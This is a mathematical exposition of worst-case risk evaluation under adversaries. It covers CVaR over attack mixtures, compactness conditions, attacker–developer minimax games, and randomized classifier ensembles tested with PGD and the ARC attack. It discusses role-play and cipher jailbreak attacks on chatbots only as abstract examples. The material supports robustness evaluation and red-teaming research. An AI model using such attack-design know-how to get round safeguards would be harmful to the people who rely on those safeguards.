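$$\sup_Q\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Q)=\min_{0\le t\le M}\left\{t+\frac1\alpha\sup_Q\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(L-t)_+\big]\right\}.$$

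For each fixed threshold, the inner problem is an ordinary expected loss, so a search over single attacks is enough.

In the example, for thresholds between 0 and 5, the expression in braces is $5+0.5t$ for A and $50-9t$ for B. The larger of the two is lowest where the lines cross, at $t=45/9.5$, or about 4.74. It equals 7.37 there, the same as the maximum over mixtures.

The crossing also gives the worst mixture. The lines have slopes of 0.5 and −9, which cancel when weighted by $18/19$ and $1/19$. For any finite list of attacks, a worst mixture can always be made from at most two of them, because at the best threshold either a single attack has its own minimum or one of the tied attacks has a rising line and another a falling one.

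This method takes little more work than testing single attacks. The evaluator can reuse the recorded losses for every threshold, and the expression in braces is convex in $t$, so a simple one-dimensional search finds its minimum. Even a rough search is useful because every threshold gives an upper bound on the worst-case CVaR. At $t=5$, for example, the bound is 7.5.

Choosing the threshold in a particular way shows how wrong a search over single attacks can be. Suppose losses are never negative, and let $c$ be the highest CVaR of any single attack. Under each attack, losses above $c$ occur in at most a share $\alpha$ of cases, since otherwise its CVaR would exceed $c$. These losses therefore all belong to the worst share $\alpha$, so

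$$\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-c)_+\big]\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le c.$$

With the threshold $t=c$, the upper bound is then at most $2c$, so no mixture can have more than twice the CVaR of the worst single attack. The ratio can come close to two. If A caused a loss of 5,000 with probability 0.01%, both attacks would still have a CVaR of 5, but the worst mixture would have a CVaR of about 9.5.

We can also swap the maximum over $Q$ and the minimum over $t$ for the variance. The average of $(L-t)^2$ is $t^2-t+5$ for A and $(5-t)^2$ for B. The larger of these is lowest at $t=20/9$, where both are about 7.72. Zou's family of measures can also be written as a minimum over thresholds, and the swap is valid there because the expression is concave in $Q$ and convex in $t$.

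### Risk per attack and risk of pooled outcomes

All the CVaR figures for mixtures so far pool the outcomes first and then average the worst 10%. An evaluator could instead compute the CVaR of each attack and average the results. For attacks $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$ used with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the average is

$$\sum_i p_i\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Q_i),$$

which is affine in the probabilities, so no mixture exceeds the worst single attack.

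The two calculations measure different risks. Suppose 19 hospitals use the same model on equal numbers of patients. Eighteen of them have losses like those from A, and one has losses like those from B. Every hospital has a CVaR of 5, so the average CVaR is 5, but the worst 10% of all patients have an average loss of 7.37. A regulator comparing hospitals may want the average CVaR, while a developer liable for all the patients needs the CVaR of the pooled losses.

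A third option, which Li and colleagues use, is to take the CVaR of group averages. This CVaR can never exceed the highest group average, which is 5 here, so testing single groups is enough. But averaging reduces group A to its mean loss of 0.5, so its rare losses of 10 no longer count as a tail.

In the table, the adversary can use any mixture of a finite list of attacks. The figures are the highest values over all mixtures of A and B. Value-at-risk and CVaR are taken at the 10% level.

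| Measure | Convex in the loss? | Shape in the distribution | Highest value for A and B | Are single attacks enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | Yes | Affine | 5, at B | Yes |
| Entropic measure, $\theta=1$ | Yes | Concave, but also quasiconvex | 7.01, at A | Yes |
| Expectile, $\tau=95\%$ | Yes | Quasiconvex | 5, at every mixture | Yes |
| Value-at-risk | No | Quasiconvex | 5, at B and many mixtures | Yes |
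| CVaR of pooled outcomes | Yes | Concave | 7.37, with A used 18 times in 19 | Only at each fixed threshold, or if the loss is 0 or 1 |
| Variance | Yes | Concave | 7.72, with A used about 62% of the time | Only at each fixed threshold |
| Average of each attack's CVaR | Yes | Affine | 5, at every mixture | Yes |
| Ratio of two averages | Not applicable | Quasiconvex | Not applicable | Yes |
| Absolute bias, divergence from a reference, regret | Not applicable | Convex | Not applicable | Yes |

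## Sets that are not compact and losses that jump

Besides convexity, Bauer's principle requires a compact uncertainty set and an upper semicontinuous risk. If either condition fails, there may be no worst attack, the set may have no extreme points, or every extreme point may do much less harm than other members of the set. A missing maximum usually matters little to an evaluator, because some attacks come arbitrarily close to the supremum. But if no extreme point comes close to it, an evaluator who tests only extreme points can mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

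### Prompts of unlimited length

Suppose a chatbot fails against a prompt of $n$ tokens with probability $1-1/n$. The supremum of the failure rates is 1, but no prompt reaches it. Mixtures do not reach it either. If the adversary sends prompts of length $n$ with probability $q_n$, then

$$R(Q)=\sum_n q_n\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)=1-\sum_n\frac{q_n}{n}<1.$$

The set of distributions over lengths is not compact. The point masses on lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on have no cluster point, because the probability of any finite range of lengths eventually drops to 0, and no distribution can give every length probability 0.

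An evaluator who measures expected loss still misses nothing by ignoring mixtures, because a mixture's expected loss is an average over single prompts and cannot exceed all of their losses. A single prompt of 1,000 tokens already has a failure rate of 99.9%.

In practice, a language model's context window limits how much text it can read at once, so the list of possible prompts is finite and a worst one exists. A limit on the average prompt length also makes the set of allowed prompt distributions compact. If the average may not exceed 100 tokens, at most a tenth of the prompts can have 1,000 tokens or more, so no fixed share of the probability can move to ever longer prompts. Since $1/n$ is convex in $n$, its average is at least $1/100$. The failure rate is therefore at most 99%, which the adversary reaches by always sending 100 tokens.

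### Attackers who must add smooth noise

Now suppose the adversary changes the brightness of an image by a random amount $t$ between −1 and 1, and the distribution of $t$ must have a density. This rules out point masses, and Henrion and colleagues note that it leaves no extreme points at all. To see why, take any density $q$ and choose $m$ so that half of the probability lies on each side of it. Define

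$$q_1(t)=\begin{cases}2q(t)&\text{if }t<m,\\0&\text{if }t\ge m,\end{cases}\qquad q_2(t)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }t<m,\\2q(t)&\text{if }t\ge m.\end{cases}$$

Both are densities, and $q$ is their average. Every distribution in the set is therefore a mixture of two others in the set, so there are no extreme points for an evaluator to search.

Testing single attacks can overstate the risk when the adversary can only use smooth noise. If a classifier fails only when $t$ is exactly 0.4, that single attack always works, but smooth noise hits 0.4 with probability 0, so the true worst-case failure rate is 0. If the classifier fails for every $t$ from 0.3 to 0.5, uniform noise on that interval always works, and testing single attacks gives the right answer.

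The set is not compact because the noise can become narrower without limit. Uniform distributions on shorter and shorter intervals around 0.4 converge to the point mass at 0.4, which has no density. An upper limit $C$ on the density prevents this. Every allowed distribution then satisfies

$$Q(A)\le C\,|A|,$$

where $|A|$ is the total length of the set $A$. Weak limits preserve this inequality for open sets, and it extends from open sets to all others, so the set of allowed distributions is closed. It is also compact, because the range of $t$ is.

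This capped set is the set of subpopulations of at least a given size when the population is uniform. Its extreme points are the uniform distributions on subsets of total length $1/C$. With $C=1$, the noise must cover at least half of the range from −1 to 1. A classifier that fails only when the noise is between 0.3 and 0.5 then has a worst-case failure rate of 20%, while testing single attacks would give 100%.

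A penalty on narrow noise can replace the cap. Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, measure the distance of $Q$ from the data $P$ by

$$\inf_\gamma\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c(x,x')]+\varepsilon\,D(\gamma\,\|\,P\times\nu)\Big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a transport plan, $c$ is the cost of moving an input, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\nu$ is a reference distribution representing prior knowledge about the noise. The paper proves that the distributions within distance $\rho$ of the data form a convex set. The set is also compact under mild conditions on the cost.

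If the data consist of one input, the second term is $\varepsilon D(Q\,\|\,\nu)$. When $\nu$ is uniform, this term equals $\varepsilon\log(1/w)$ for uniform noise that covers a share $w$ of the range, so it grows without limit as the noise narrows. For $\rho=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, such noise must cover at least $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the range.

The set now has extreme points, but none of them is deterministic if $\nu$ has a density. As in a Kullback–Leibler ball, every distribution at the full distance $\rho$ is an extreme point. Cescon and colleagues give an example with two data points, a quadratic loss and a normal reference distribution. In it, the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball is supported on two points, while the worst one in their set is continuous. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the worst distribution moves toward $\nu$. The evaluation's result can therefore depend heavily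 on how well the evaluator chose $\nu$.

### Extreme points that miss the worst case

A small change to the smooth-noise example produces a more dangerous failure. Let the adversary either leave the image alone or add smooth noise, and allow every mixture of the two:

$$(1-w)\,\delta_0+w\,Q,\qquad 0\le w\le1,$$

where $\delta_0$ is the point mass at $t=0$ and $Q$ has a density. The point mass is extreme. If $w>0$, we can split $Q$ as before, so no other member of the set is extreme.

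Suppose the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly but fails for every $t$ from 0.3 to 0.5. An evaluator who checked the only extreme point would find a failure rate of 0, although uniform noise between 0.3 and 0.5 makes the classifier fail every time. The set is convex, the risk is affine and upper semicontinuous, and a worst case exists, so the only missing condition is compactness. The evaluator would complete the search normally and get the wrong answer, whereas in the previous example they would at least notice that there was nothing to search.

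### Rare and very large attacks

Compactness does not guarantee a worst case if the loss can grow without limit. Suppose an adversary spends an amount $x\ge0$ on each attempt, may spend at most 1 on average, and causes a loss of

$$\ell(x)=\frac{x^2}{1+x}.$$

If the adversary spends 9 with probability $1/9$ and nothing otherwise, the average spending is 1 and the expected loss is $8.1/9=0.9$. Spending 99 with probability $1/99$ raises the expected loss to 0.99. In general, spending $m$ with probability $1/m$ gives $m/(1+m)$, so the supremum is at least 1. It is exactly 1, and no distribution reaches it, because

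$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)]=\mathbb{E}[x]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{x}{1+x}\Big],$$

and the last term is positive unless the adversary never spends anything.

The set of distributions is compact here. It is tight because the probability of spending more than $k$ is at most $1/k$, and weak limits also satisfy the bound on the average. But the expected loss is not upper semicontinuous. As $m$ grows, the distributions that put probability $1/m$ on $m$ converge weakly to the point mass at 0, and their expected losses converge to 1, but the loss at 0 is 0.

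Each of these two-point distributions is an extreme point, so the extreme points still come arbitrarily close to the supremum. But a deterministic adversary, which uses a single attack, can spend at most 1 per attempt and cause a loss of at most 0.5, half of the supremum.

### When a Wasserstein ball has a worst case

The distributions in the spending example form a Wasserstein ball of radius 1 around the point mass at 0, with exponent $p=1$. Yue and colleagues show that a Wasserstein ball is compact if two conditions hold. First, the reference distribution must have a finite $p$-th moment, meaning that the average of $d(x,x_0)^p$ is finite for some fixed input $x_0$. Second, the set of inputs at distance $r$ or less from $x_0$ must be compact for every $r$. The first condition holds for every finite data set, and the second holds for images stored as lists of numbers, even if the numbers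 have no upper limit. Without the second condition, some Wasserstein ball is not compact.

Whether the supremum is finite and whether the adversary can reach it depend on how fast the loss grows with distance. Both results assume that the reference distribution has a finite $p$-th moment and that the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input. Consider the bound

$$\ell(x)\le c\,\big[1+d(x,x_0)^s\big]\quad\text{for all }x,$$

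where $c$ is a constant. The supremum is finite exactly when some $c$ and $x_0$ satisfy this bound with $s=p$. The adversary can reach it if the bound holds for some $s$ smaller than $p$.

We can see why by following a small share of probability. Moving a share $\eta$ over a distance $D$ costs $\eta D^p$, which may not exceed $r^p$ in a ball of radius $r$. The share is therefore at most $(r/D)^p$, and it adds about

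$$\Big(\frac rD\Big)^p\ell(x)$$

to the expected loss. If the loss grows faster than $D^p$, the adversary can make this as large as desired by moving less and less probability farther and farther. If it grows more slowly, very distant inputs contribute almost nothing, so the adversary has no reason to keep moving probability outward. The proof by Yue and colleagues turns this into a uniform bound. Inputs beyond distance $D$ can contribute at most a constant times $D^{s-p}$, so cutting off the loss there barely changes any expected loss in the ball.

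The spending example is the borderline case, since $x^2/(1+x)$ grows like $x$ and $p=1$. The supremum is finite, but the condition for reaching it fails. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, since always spending 1 reaches the supremum for the loss $\ell(x)=x$, which grows at the same rate. With $\ell(x)=x^2$, spending $m$ with probability $1/m$ causes an expected loss of $m$, so the supremum is infinite.

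The choice of $p$ can therefore determine whether a deterministic test finds the worst case. With $p=2$, the average of $x^2$ may not exceed 1, and the adversary maximizes the expected value of $x^2/(1+x)$ by choosing $x=1$ every time, because the loss is a concave function of $x^2$. A deterministic test finds this worst-case expected loss of 0.5, while under $p=1$ the same test finds only half of the supremum. An evaluator with no strong reason to prefer one exponent should probably report both figures.

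These growth conditions matter only for unbounded losses. A failure rate or any other bounded score satisfies the bound for every positive $s$, so the adversary can reach the supremum whenever the score is upper semicontinuous.

### Pass or fail scores

Whether a pass-or-fail score is upper semicontinuous depends on how the evaluator treats ties. Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, and suppose that $g$ is continuous. If a tie counts as a failure, the set of failures is

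$$F=\{x:g(x)\le0\},$$

which is closed. The loss is 1 on $F$ and 0 elsewhere, and it is upper semicontinuous because a limit of failures is a failure.

The failure rate $Q(F)$ is then upper semicontinuous in the distribution. To prove this, let $d(x,F)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $F$, and define

$$h_k(x)=\max\{0,\;1-k\,d(x,F)\}.$$

Each $h_k$ is a bounded continuous function that equals 1 on $F$. If $Q_n$ converges weakly to $Q$, then $Q_n(F)\le\mathbb{E}_{Q_n}[h_k]$, and the right-hand side converges to $\mathbb{E}_Q[h_k]$. As $k$ grows, $\mathbb{E}_Q[h_k]$ falls to $Q(F)$. So $Q(F)$ is at least the limit of the failure rates $Q_n(F)$. On a compact uncertainty set, some distribution therefore reaches the highest failure rate.

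If ties count as passes, the failures form the open set where $g(x)<0$, and the failure rate is lower semicontinuous instead. Suppose a classifier ties on one particular image when the brightness changes by exactly 0.3 and fails for larger changes. The result depends on both the treatment of ties and the kind of limit on the adversary:

| Limit on the brightness change | Ties count as failures | Ties count as passes |
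| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 0.3 in every attempt | 100%, reached | 0%, reached |
| At most 0.3 on average | 100%, reached | 100%, not reached |

If the limit applies to the average change in brightness and ties count as passes, the adversary can change the brightness by $0.3+\eta$ with probability $0.3/(0.3+\eta)$ and otherwise do nothing. The attack causes a failure with that same probability, which approaches 100% as $\eta$ shrinks. A deterministic adversary cannot change the brightness by more than 0.3, so a test limited to deterministic attacks finds no failures. If ties count as failures, a deterministic change of 0.3 always causes one.

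The first row of the table is a limiting case of the second. As the exponent $p$ of a Wasserstein ball grows, longer moves count for relatively more, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains that eventually only the longest one matters. In the limit, the ball restricts how far each input can move individually. The treatment of ties can then change both the supremum and whether the adversary can reach it.

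For evaluators of image classifiers, counting ties as failures is the safer convention, because it never lowers the reported risk and it guarantees that some input in a compact set attains the worst case. For prompts, ties do not affect semicontinuity. Prompts are separate points, so a sequence converges only if it eventually repeats the same prompt, which makes every loss continuous.

### What survives without compactness

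Several theorems replace compactness with another condition, and most of them preserve the supremum but not the maximum. Heinrich von Weizsäcker and Gerhard Winkler proved one for sets defined by limits on averages. As Henrion and colleagues explain, it applies to all distributions whose probabilities can be approximated from inside by compact sets, which includes every distribution on lists of numbers. If the allowed averages form a closed convex set, every allowed $Q$ is an average of extreme points, possibly infinitely many of them:

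$$Q(A)=\int E(A)\,d\Pi(E)\quad\text{for every set of attacks }A,$$

where $\Pi$ is a probability distribution over the extreme points $E$. For a loss bounded from above or below, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\int\mathbb{E}_E[\ell]\,d\Pi(E)\le\sup_E\mathbb{E}_E[\ell].$$

This extends the argument about averages from the three-attack example to infinite mixtures. It applies to prompts of unlimited length and to the spending example. In both, deterministic attacks have the same supremum as distributions over them, although no distribution attains it.

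The more general result by Henrion and colleagues requires every point mass to be available before the limits on averages apply. Its proof uses no infinite mixtures. Given an allowed distribution, the Richter–Tchakaloff theorem gives another that uses only finitely many attacks and has the same constrained averages and expected loss. The allowed ways to reweight those attacks form a compact convex set in finitely many dimensions, so by Bauer's principle it has an extreme point with at least as high an expected loss. That point is also extreme in the full set, because any two distributions that mix to produce it must use only these attacks. The smooth-noise sets do not meet the point-mass condition, since one contains no point masses and the other contains only $\delta_0$.

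For risks other than expected loss, *Optimization Of Quasi-convex Function Over Product Measure Sets*, by Stenger, Gamboa and Keller, gives a version of Bauer's principle with a different kind of semicontinuity. Suppose that every $Q$ in the uncertainty set is an average, possibly infinite, of members of some smaller set $\Delta$, and that the risk is quasiconvex and lower semicontinuous. Then the supremum over $\Delta$ equals the supremum over the whole set. To prove this, let $a$ be the supremum over $\Delta$ and consider

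$$\{Q:R(Q)\le a\}.$$

This set contains $\Delta$. It is convex because $R$ is quasiconvex, and closed because $R$ is lower semicontinuous. It therefore contains all mixtures of members of $\Delta$ and all limits of such mixtures, which include every $Q$ in the uncertainty set.

Lower semicontinuity is what the three-line proof of Bauer's principle needed to extend to limits, but it does not guarantee a maximum. Although the paper's abstract describes the maximum as "reached", the theorem proves only that the two suprema are equal. The spending example has no maximum, yet it meets all of the theorem's conditions, because the expected value of a continuous, nonnegative loss is lower semicontinuous.

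The set $\Delta$ does not have to consist of extreme points, so the theorem can help even when there are none. For smooth noise with density $q$, let $A_s$ be the set where $q(t)>s$. Then

$$q(t)=\int_0^\infty |A_s|\,\frac{\mathbf 1\{t\in A_s\}}{|A_s|}\,ds,$$

where the integral runs over those $s$ for which $A_s$ has positive length. The fraction is the density of the uniform distribution on $A_s$, and the weights $|A_s|$ integrate to 1. So every smooth distribution is an average of uniform distributions on subsets, and the evaluator can search those instead.

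Stenger and colleagues also treat several independent inputs one at a time, as Jin and Sun do. If input $i$ has $N_i$ limits of its own and there are $N$ limits on averages that involve several inputs, input $i$ needs at most $N_i+N+1$ values. If an input must also be unimodal, meaning that its density rises to a single peak and then falls, the theorem uses mixtures of uniform distributions that each stretch from the peak to some other point, instead of mixtures of single values.

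They apply this to the height of a dike, using a simple model of a river with four uncertain inputs, one of them unimodal. With standard assumptions about the inputs, the 95% quantile of the flood height is 2.75 metres. When they keep only the ranges, certain averages and the position of the unimodal input's peak, the worst-case quantile is 3.05 metres. Bauer's principle does not cover the left quantile they use, but their theorem does, because the left quantile is lower semicontinuous when the river model is continuous.

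For expected loss, they need no semicontinuity at all. The supremum survives for any risk that satisfies

$$R(Q)=\int R(E)\,d\Pi(E)$$

whenever $Q$ is the average of members $E$ of $\Delta$ under $\Pi$. The failure rate satisfies this formula however the evaluator treats ties. The supremum also survives for a ratio of two such risks with a positive denominator.

A risk that is affine for mixtures of two distributions can still be higher for a randomized adversary than for any deterministic one. Suppose a filter blocks every exact repeat of an earlier attack, and every new attack succeeds. The adversary draws each attack independently from a distribution $Q$ on the interval from 0 to 1, and the risk is the long-run success rate. An attack with positive probability keeps recurring but succeeds only once, so the risk is 1 minus the total probability of all such attacks. This risk is affine in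 $Q$, and the set of all distributions on the interval is compact. But the risk is 0 for every point mass and 1 for the uniform distribution, which is an average of infinitely many point masses.

The risk in this example is not upper semicontinuous, because it drops from 1 to 0 when uniform noise narrows to a point. It is also not lower semicontinuous, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when finite mixtures of point masses approach the uniform distribution. An evaluator who replayed single attacks would conclude that the filter works perfectly. If the evaluator counts a whole sequence of attempts as one attack, the adversary can succeed every time without randomness by using a fixed list of different attacks.

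Finally, an evaluator may add two convex risks that have different kinds of semicontinuity, such as a failure rate that counts ties as failures and a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lower semicontinuous. *Remarks on the Γ-regularization of Non-convex and Non-semi-continuous Functions* covers such sums on a compact convex set $K$. Let $R_-$ be convex and lower semicontinuous, and let $R_+$ be convex and upper semicontinuous. On such a set, $R_-$ is the supremum of the continuous affine functions $m$ that lie below it. For each $m$, the sum $m+R_+$ is convex and upper semicontinuous, so Bauer's principle applies to it. Since the order of two suprema does not matter,

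$$\begin{aligned}\sup_K\,(R_-+R_+)&=\sup_m\,\sup_K\,(m+R_+)\\&=\sup_m\,\sup_{\mathrm{ext}\,K}(m+R_+)\\&=\sup_{\mathrm{ext}\,K}(R_-+R_+),\end{aligned}$$

where $\mathrm{ext}\,K$ is the set of extreme points.

The maximum can still fail to exist. For example, the attack from the first section causes a loss of $t$ below full strength but trips a filter at $t=1$. If we add a penalty of 0.5 when the adversary uses $t=0$, the expected loss from the attack is lower semicontinuous and the expected penalty is upper semicontinuous, but their sum is neither. No distribution over strengths reaches the supremum of 1, although the single attack $t=0.99$ gives 0.99.

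## Attackers who must commit before the model responds

In every case so far, the adversary saw the finished model and then chose an attack. If the adversary has to choose first and the developer can respond, a single attack is often a poor choice, because the developer only has to defend against that one. Evaluators are in this position when they publish a fixed set of tests, since developers can train their next models on those tests.

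### The order of moves

Suppose a developer can patch a chatbot in two ways but has time for only one. One patch works mainly against role-play prompts, and the other against requests written in a cipher. The attacks then succeed at these rates:

| | Role-play attack | Cipher attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play patch | 5% | 40% |
| Cipher patch | 40% | 5% |

If the developer moves first, the attacker uses whichever attack the patch does not cover and succeeds in 40% of attempts. Mixing the two attacks would lower this rate.

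Now let the attacker move first, using the cipher attack with probability $w$ and role-play otherwise. The developer knows $w$ and picks the better patch, so the success rate in percent is

$$V(w)=\min\{5+35w,\;40-35w\}.$$

Either attack on its own succeeds in only 5% of attempts, but an even mixture succeeds in 22.5%.

The same thing can happen with any set of models. If the developer can respond with any model $\theta$ from some set, and $\ell_\theta$ is that model's loss, an attacker who commits to $Q$ obtains

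$$V(Q)=\inf_\theta\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta].$$

Like CVaR, $V$ is an infimum of affine functions of $Q$ and therefore concave, so Bauer's principle no longer implies that a single attack is enough.

The principle still limits how many attacks the adversary has to mix. Suppose there are finitely many attacks and the developer has $K$ possible responses, with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$. Let $Q^*$ be a best mixture, and consider all distributions that give the differences $\ell_k-\ell_1$ the same averages as $Q^*$ does. These are $K-1$ constraints, so by Winkler's theorem every extreme point of this set uses at most $K$ attacks. At least one extreme point makes the average of $\ell_1$ at least as high as under $Q^*$. Since the average differences are fixed, the averages of the other losses are also at least as high, and so is the minimum of the $K$ averages. With two patches, the attacker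 therefore never needs more than two attacks. Retraining a neural network allows infinitely many responses, so the argument gives no bound there.

The developer may randomise too, for example by sending each request to one of the two patched chatbots with equal probability. An attacker who knows these probabilities but cannot see which chatbot will answer succeeds in 22.5% of attempts with either attack. The expected loss now averages over models as well as attacks, but it is still affine in $Q$, so a single attack still achieves the worst case. If the attacker can see which chatbot will answer before choosing an attack, the success rate returns to 40%.

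### The adversarial examples game

Meunier and colleagues analyse this situation for classifiers whose inputs an attacker can move by at most $\varepsilon$. Their uncertainty set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$, introduced in the first section, is a Wasserstein ball whose cost function is zero for moves of up to $\varepsilon$ and infinite for every other change. The set is compact if every closed ball of inputs is compact, because no probability mass can move farther than $\varepsilon$ and the set contains every weak limit of its distributions.

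The result that a randomised attacker gains nothing against a fixed classifier also holds if the classifier is drawn from a known distribution $\mu$. An attack is worst-case exactly when it moves almost every input to a point where the loss, averaged over $\mu$, is as high as possible. If several points tie for an input, the attacker can always pick the same one, so a deterministic attack that maps each input to one altered input is a best reply.

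Their main theorem concerns the order of moves. Write $\mathbb{E}_{Q,\mu}$ for the average over both the altered examples and the classifiers. If both sides may randomise,

$$\inf_\mu\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\mathbb{E}_{Q,\mu}[\ell_\theta]=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\inf_\mu\mathbb{E}_{Q,\mu}[\ell_\theta].$$

The classifier commits first on the left side, and the attacker commits first on the right. In general, the right side can be lower than the left but never higher, because moving first is never an advantage here. Game theorists call the difference a duality gap, and the theorem shows that this game has none.

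The proof uses a minimax theorem of Ky Fan, which requires a compact convex set of attacks and a payoff that is concave and upper semicontinuous in the attack and convex in the defence. The expected loss meets the payoff conditions because it is affine in both and the loss is upper semicontinuous by assumption. A best attack distribution always exists, but a best mixture of classifiers may not, so in general the theorem guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, where the most the classifier could still improve can be made arbitrarily small. With finitely many classifiers, there is an exact equilibrium.

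### An example on the line

Meunier and colleagues illustrate the need for randomisation with three points on a line. Half of the examples are at 0 and have the label −1. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, and all of these have the label +1. The attacker can move each example by at most 1. There are two classifiers:

$$f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12,\qquad f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12,$$

and each predicts the sign of its value. Without an attack, each gets a quarter of the examples wrong.

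The attacker can move every positive example to 0, where both classifiers wrongly output −1. Moving the negative examples from 0 to −1 makes $f_1$ misclassify them, and moving them to 1 makes $f_2$ misclassify them, but no single move works against both. So each classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1, while an even mixture of the two has a risk of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$.

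Now suppose the attacker commits first and moves each negative example to 1 with probability $w$ and to −1 otherwise. The defender picks the better classifier, so the risk is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\min\{w,\,1-w\}.$$

If the attack is deterministic ($w=0$ or $w=1$), the defender can limit the risk to 1/2. If the attacker instead tosses a fair coin for each example, the risk is 3/4, however the defender uses $f_1$ and $f_2$.

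The example depends on limiting the defender to these two classifiers. A classifier that always outputs +1 has a risk of 1/2 under every attack. The attacker can also guarantee a risk of 1/2 by moving all the positive examples to 0 and leaving the negative ones there, since no classifier can then tell them apart. So if the constant classifier is available, neither side needs to randomise. Meunier and colleagues give another such case, in which examples with different labels are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and a nearest-neighbour classifier therefore makes no errors under attack. Whether randomising helps depends on which models the developer can build.

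### Von Neumann and Yao

John von Neumann proved the finite version of the minimax theorem in 1928. If two players with opposed interests each have finitely many options and may randomise, the expected payoff under best play does not depend on who commits first. Andrew Yao applied this to algorithms in 1977. Yao's principle states that the expected cost of the best randomised algorithm on its worst input equals the expected cost of the best deterministic algorithm under the worst distribution of inputs. If we replace algorithms with classifiers and inputs with attacks, any distribution over attacks gives a lower bound. The worst-case expected loss of a mixture of classifiers is at least the lowest expected loss that any one of them achieves under that distribution. In the example on the line, the attacker's fair coin gives a lower bound of 3/4 on the worst-case risk of every mixture of $f_1$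 and $f_2$.

### The first reported gains

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) made an early case for randomised classifiers. It proves that if the attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each example moved or for the distance moved, no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack can be best replies to each other. The attacker pushes examples near the decision boundary across it and leaves the rest alone. The defender's best reply is to relabel the area those examples left, which moves the boundary and so changes the attacker's best reply.

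They conclude that an attack designed for an unknown classifier always does strictly less damage than one tailored to a known classifier. The lack of an equilibrium does not quite prove this, since the two levels of damage could be equal even if neither side could achieve them. They also prove that, against the penalised attacker, any deterministic classifier can be improved by mixing it with a second classifier trained to resist the best attack on the first.

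They tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour images in ten classes. They trained the first classifier on images altered by an attack, a method called adversarial training. They trained the second in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first. The mixture used the first classifier 80% of the time and the second 20%. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the total change to each pixel within a limit, here 8/255 of the brightness range. The mixture's accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 40% and 26%.

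Meunier and colleagues reported a much smaller gain in 2021. They trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 image classifiers, attacking the current mixture and updating its members in turn. On CIFAR-10, their mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point. They kept the better of two runs for each setup. Training four models took about twelve times as long as training one.

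### Better attacks on mixtures

A deterministic best reply to a mixture always exists in this game, but Meunier and colleagues note that finding one is NP-hard even for mixtures of linear classifiers. The reliability of the reported accuracies therefore depends on the attacks used to measure them.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found a flaw in the version of PGD that Pinot and colleagues had used. It maximises the average of the classifiers' training losses, not the probability that the mixture is wrong. The usual training loss for a score $f(x)$ and label $y$ is $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$. In the example on the line, the attacker can move the positive point at 1 anywhere from 0 to 2. At 0 both classifiers are wrong, and the average loss is about 0.97. At 2 only $f_1$ is wrong, but its score is so negative that the average loss is about 1.39.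 An attack on the average loss therefore moves the point to 2, where the mixture is right half the time. Over the whole data set, such an attack finds a risk of at most 1/2 instead of 3/4.

Running the attack longer does not solve this, because the attack maximises the wrong quantity. When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran PGD with ten random restarts, the measured accuracy of a mixture rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%.

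Their own attack, ARC, works through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each classifier, it looks for a change that fools it and keeps the change only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers that all label the original input correctly, they prove that ARC finds a successful attack whenever one exists.

They retrained the mixtures of Pinot and colleagues with five network architectures on CIFAR-10. The mixtures' accuracy was 14 to 20 points lower under ARC than under PGD, and every mixture did worse than a single adversarially trained network. With ResNet-20, the mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1% under PGD to 40.7% under ARC, compared with 45.7% for the single network. On ImageNet, a much larger data set, the mixture's accuracy fell from 35.9% to 19.5%, compared with 24.3% for the single network.

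Simple arithmetic could have raised doubts about the original 55%. Suppose an attacker can fool the second classifier on every image. On the 42% of images where the first classifier withstands attack, the mixture is then right at most 80% of the time, and on the other 58% at most 20% of the time. Its accuracy can therefore be at most

$$0.42\times0.8+0.58\times0.2=45.2\%.$$

Dbouk and Shanbhag later reported that the second classifier does have an adversarial risk of 1.

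### When a mixture of two classifiers helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an exact condition for two classifiers. Each example falls into one of five types:

- Some attack fools the first classifier and another fools the second, but none fools both (share $p_1$).
- A single attack fools both ($p_2$).
- Only the first can be fooled ($p_3$).
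- Only the second can be fooled ($p_4$).
- Neither can be fooled ($p_5$).

If the defender uses the classifiers with probabilities $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the adversarial risk is

$$\eta(\alpha)=p_1\max\{\alpha_1,\alpha_2\}+p_2+p_3\alpha_1+p_4\alpha_2.$$

The individual risks are $\eta_1=p_1+p_2+p_3$ and $\eta_2=p_1+p_2+p_4$. The formula is linear on each side of $\alpha_1=1/2$, so its minimum is at one of the pure classifiers or at the even mixture. The even mixture has risk $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-p_1)$, which is lower than both individual risks exactly when

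$$p_1>|\eta_1-\eta_2|.$$

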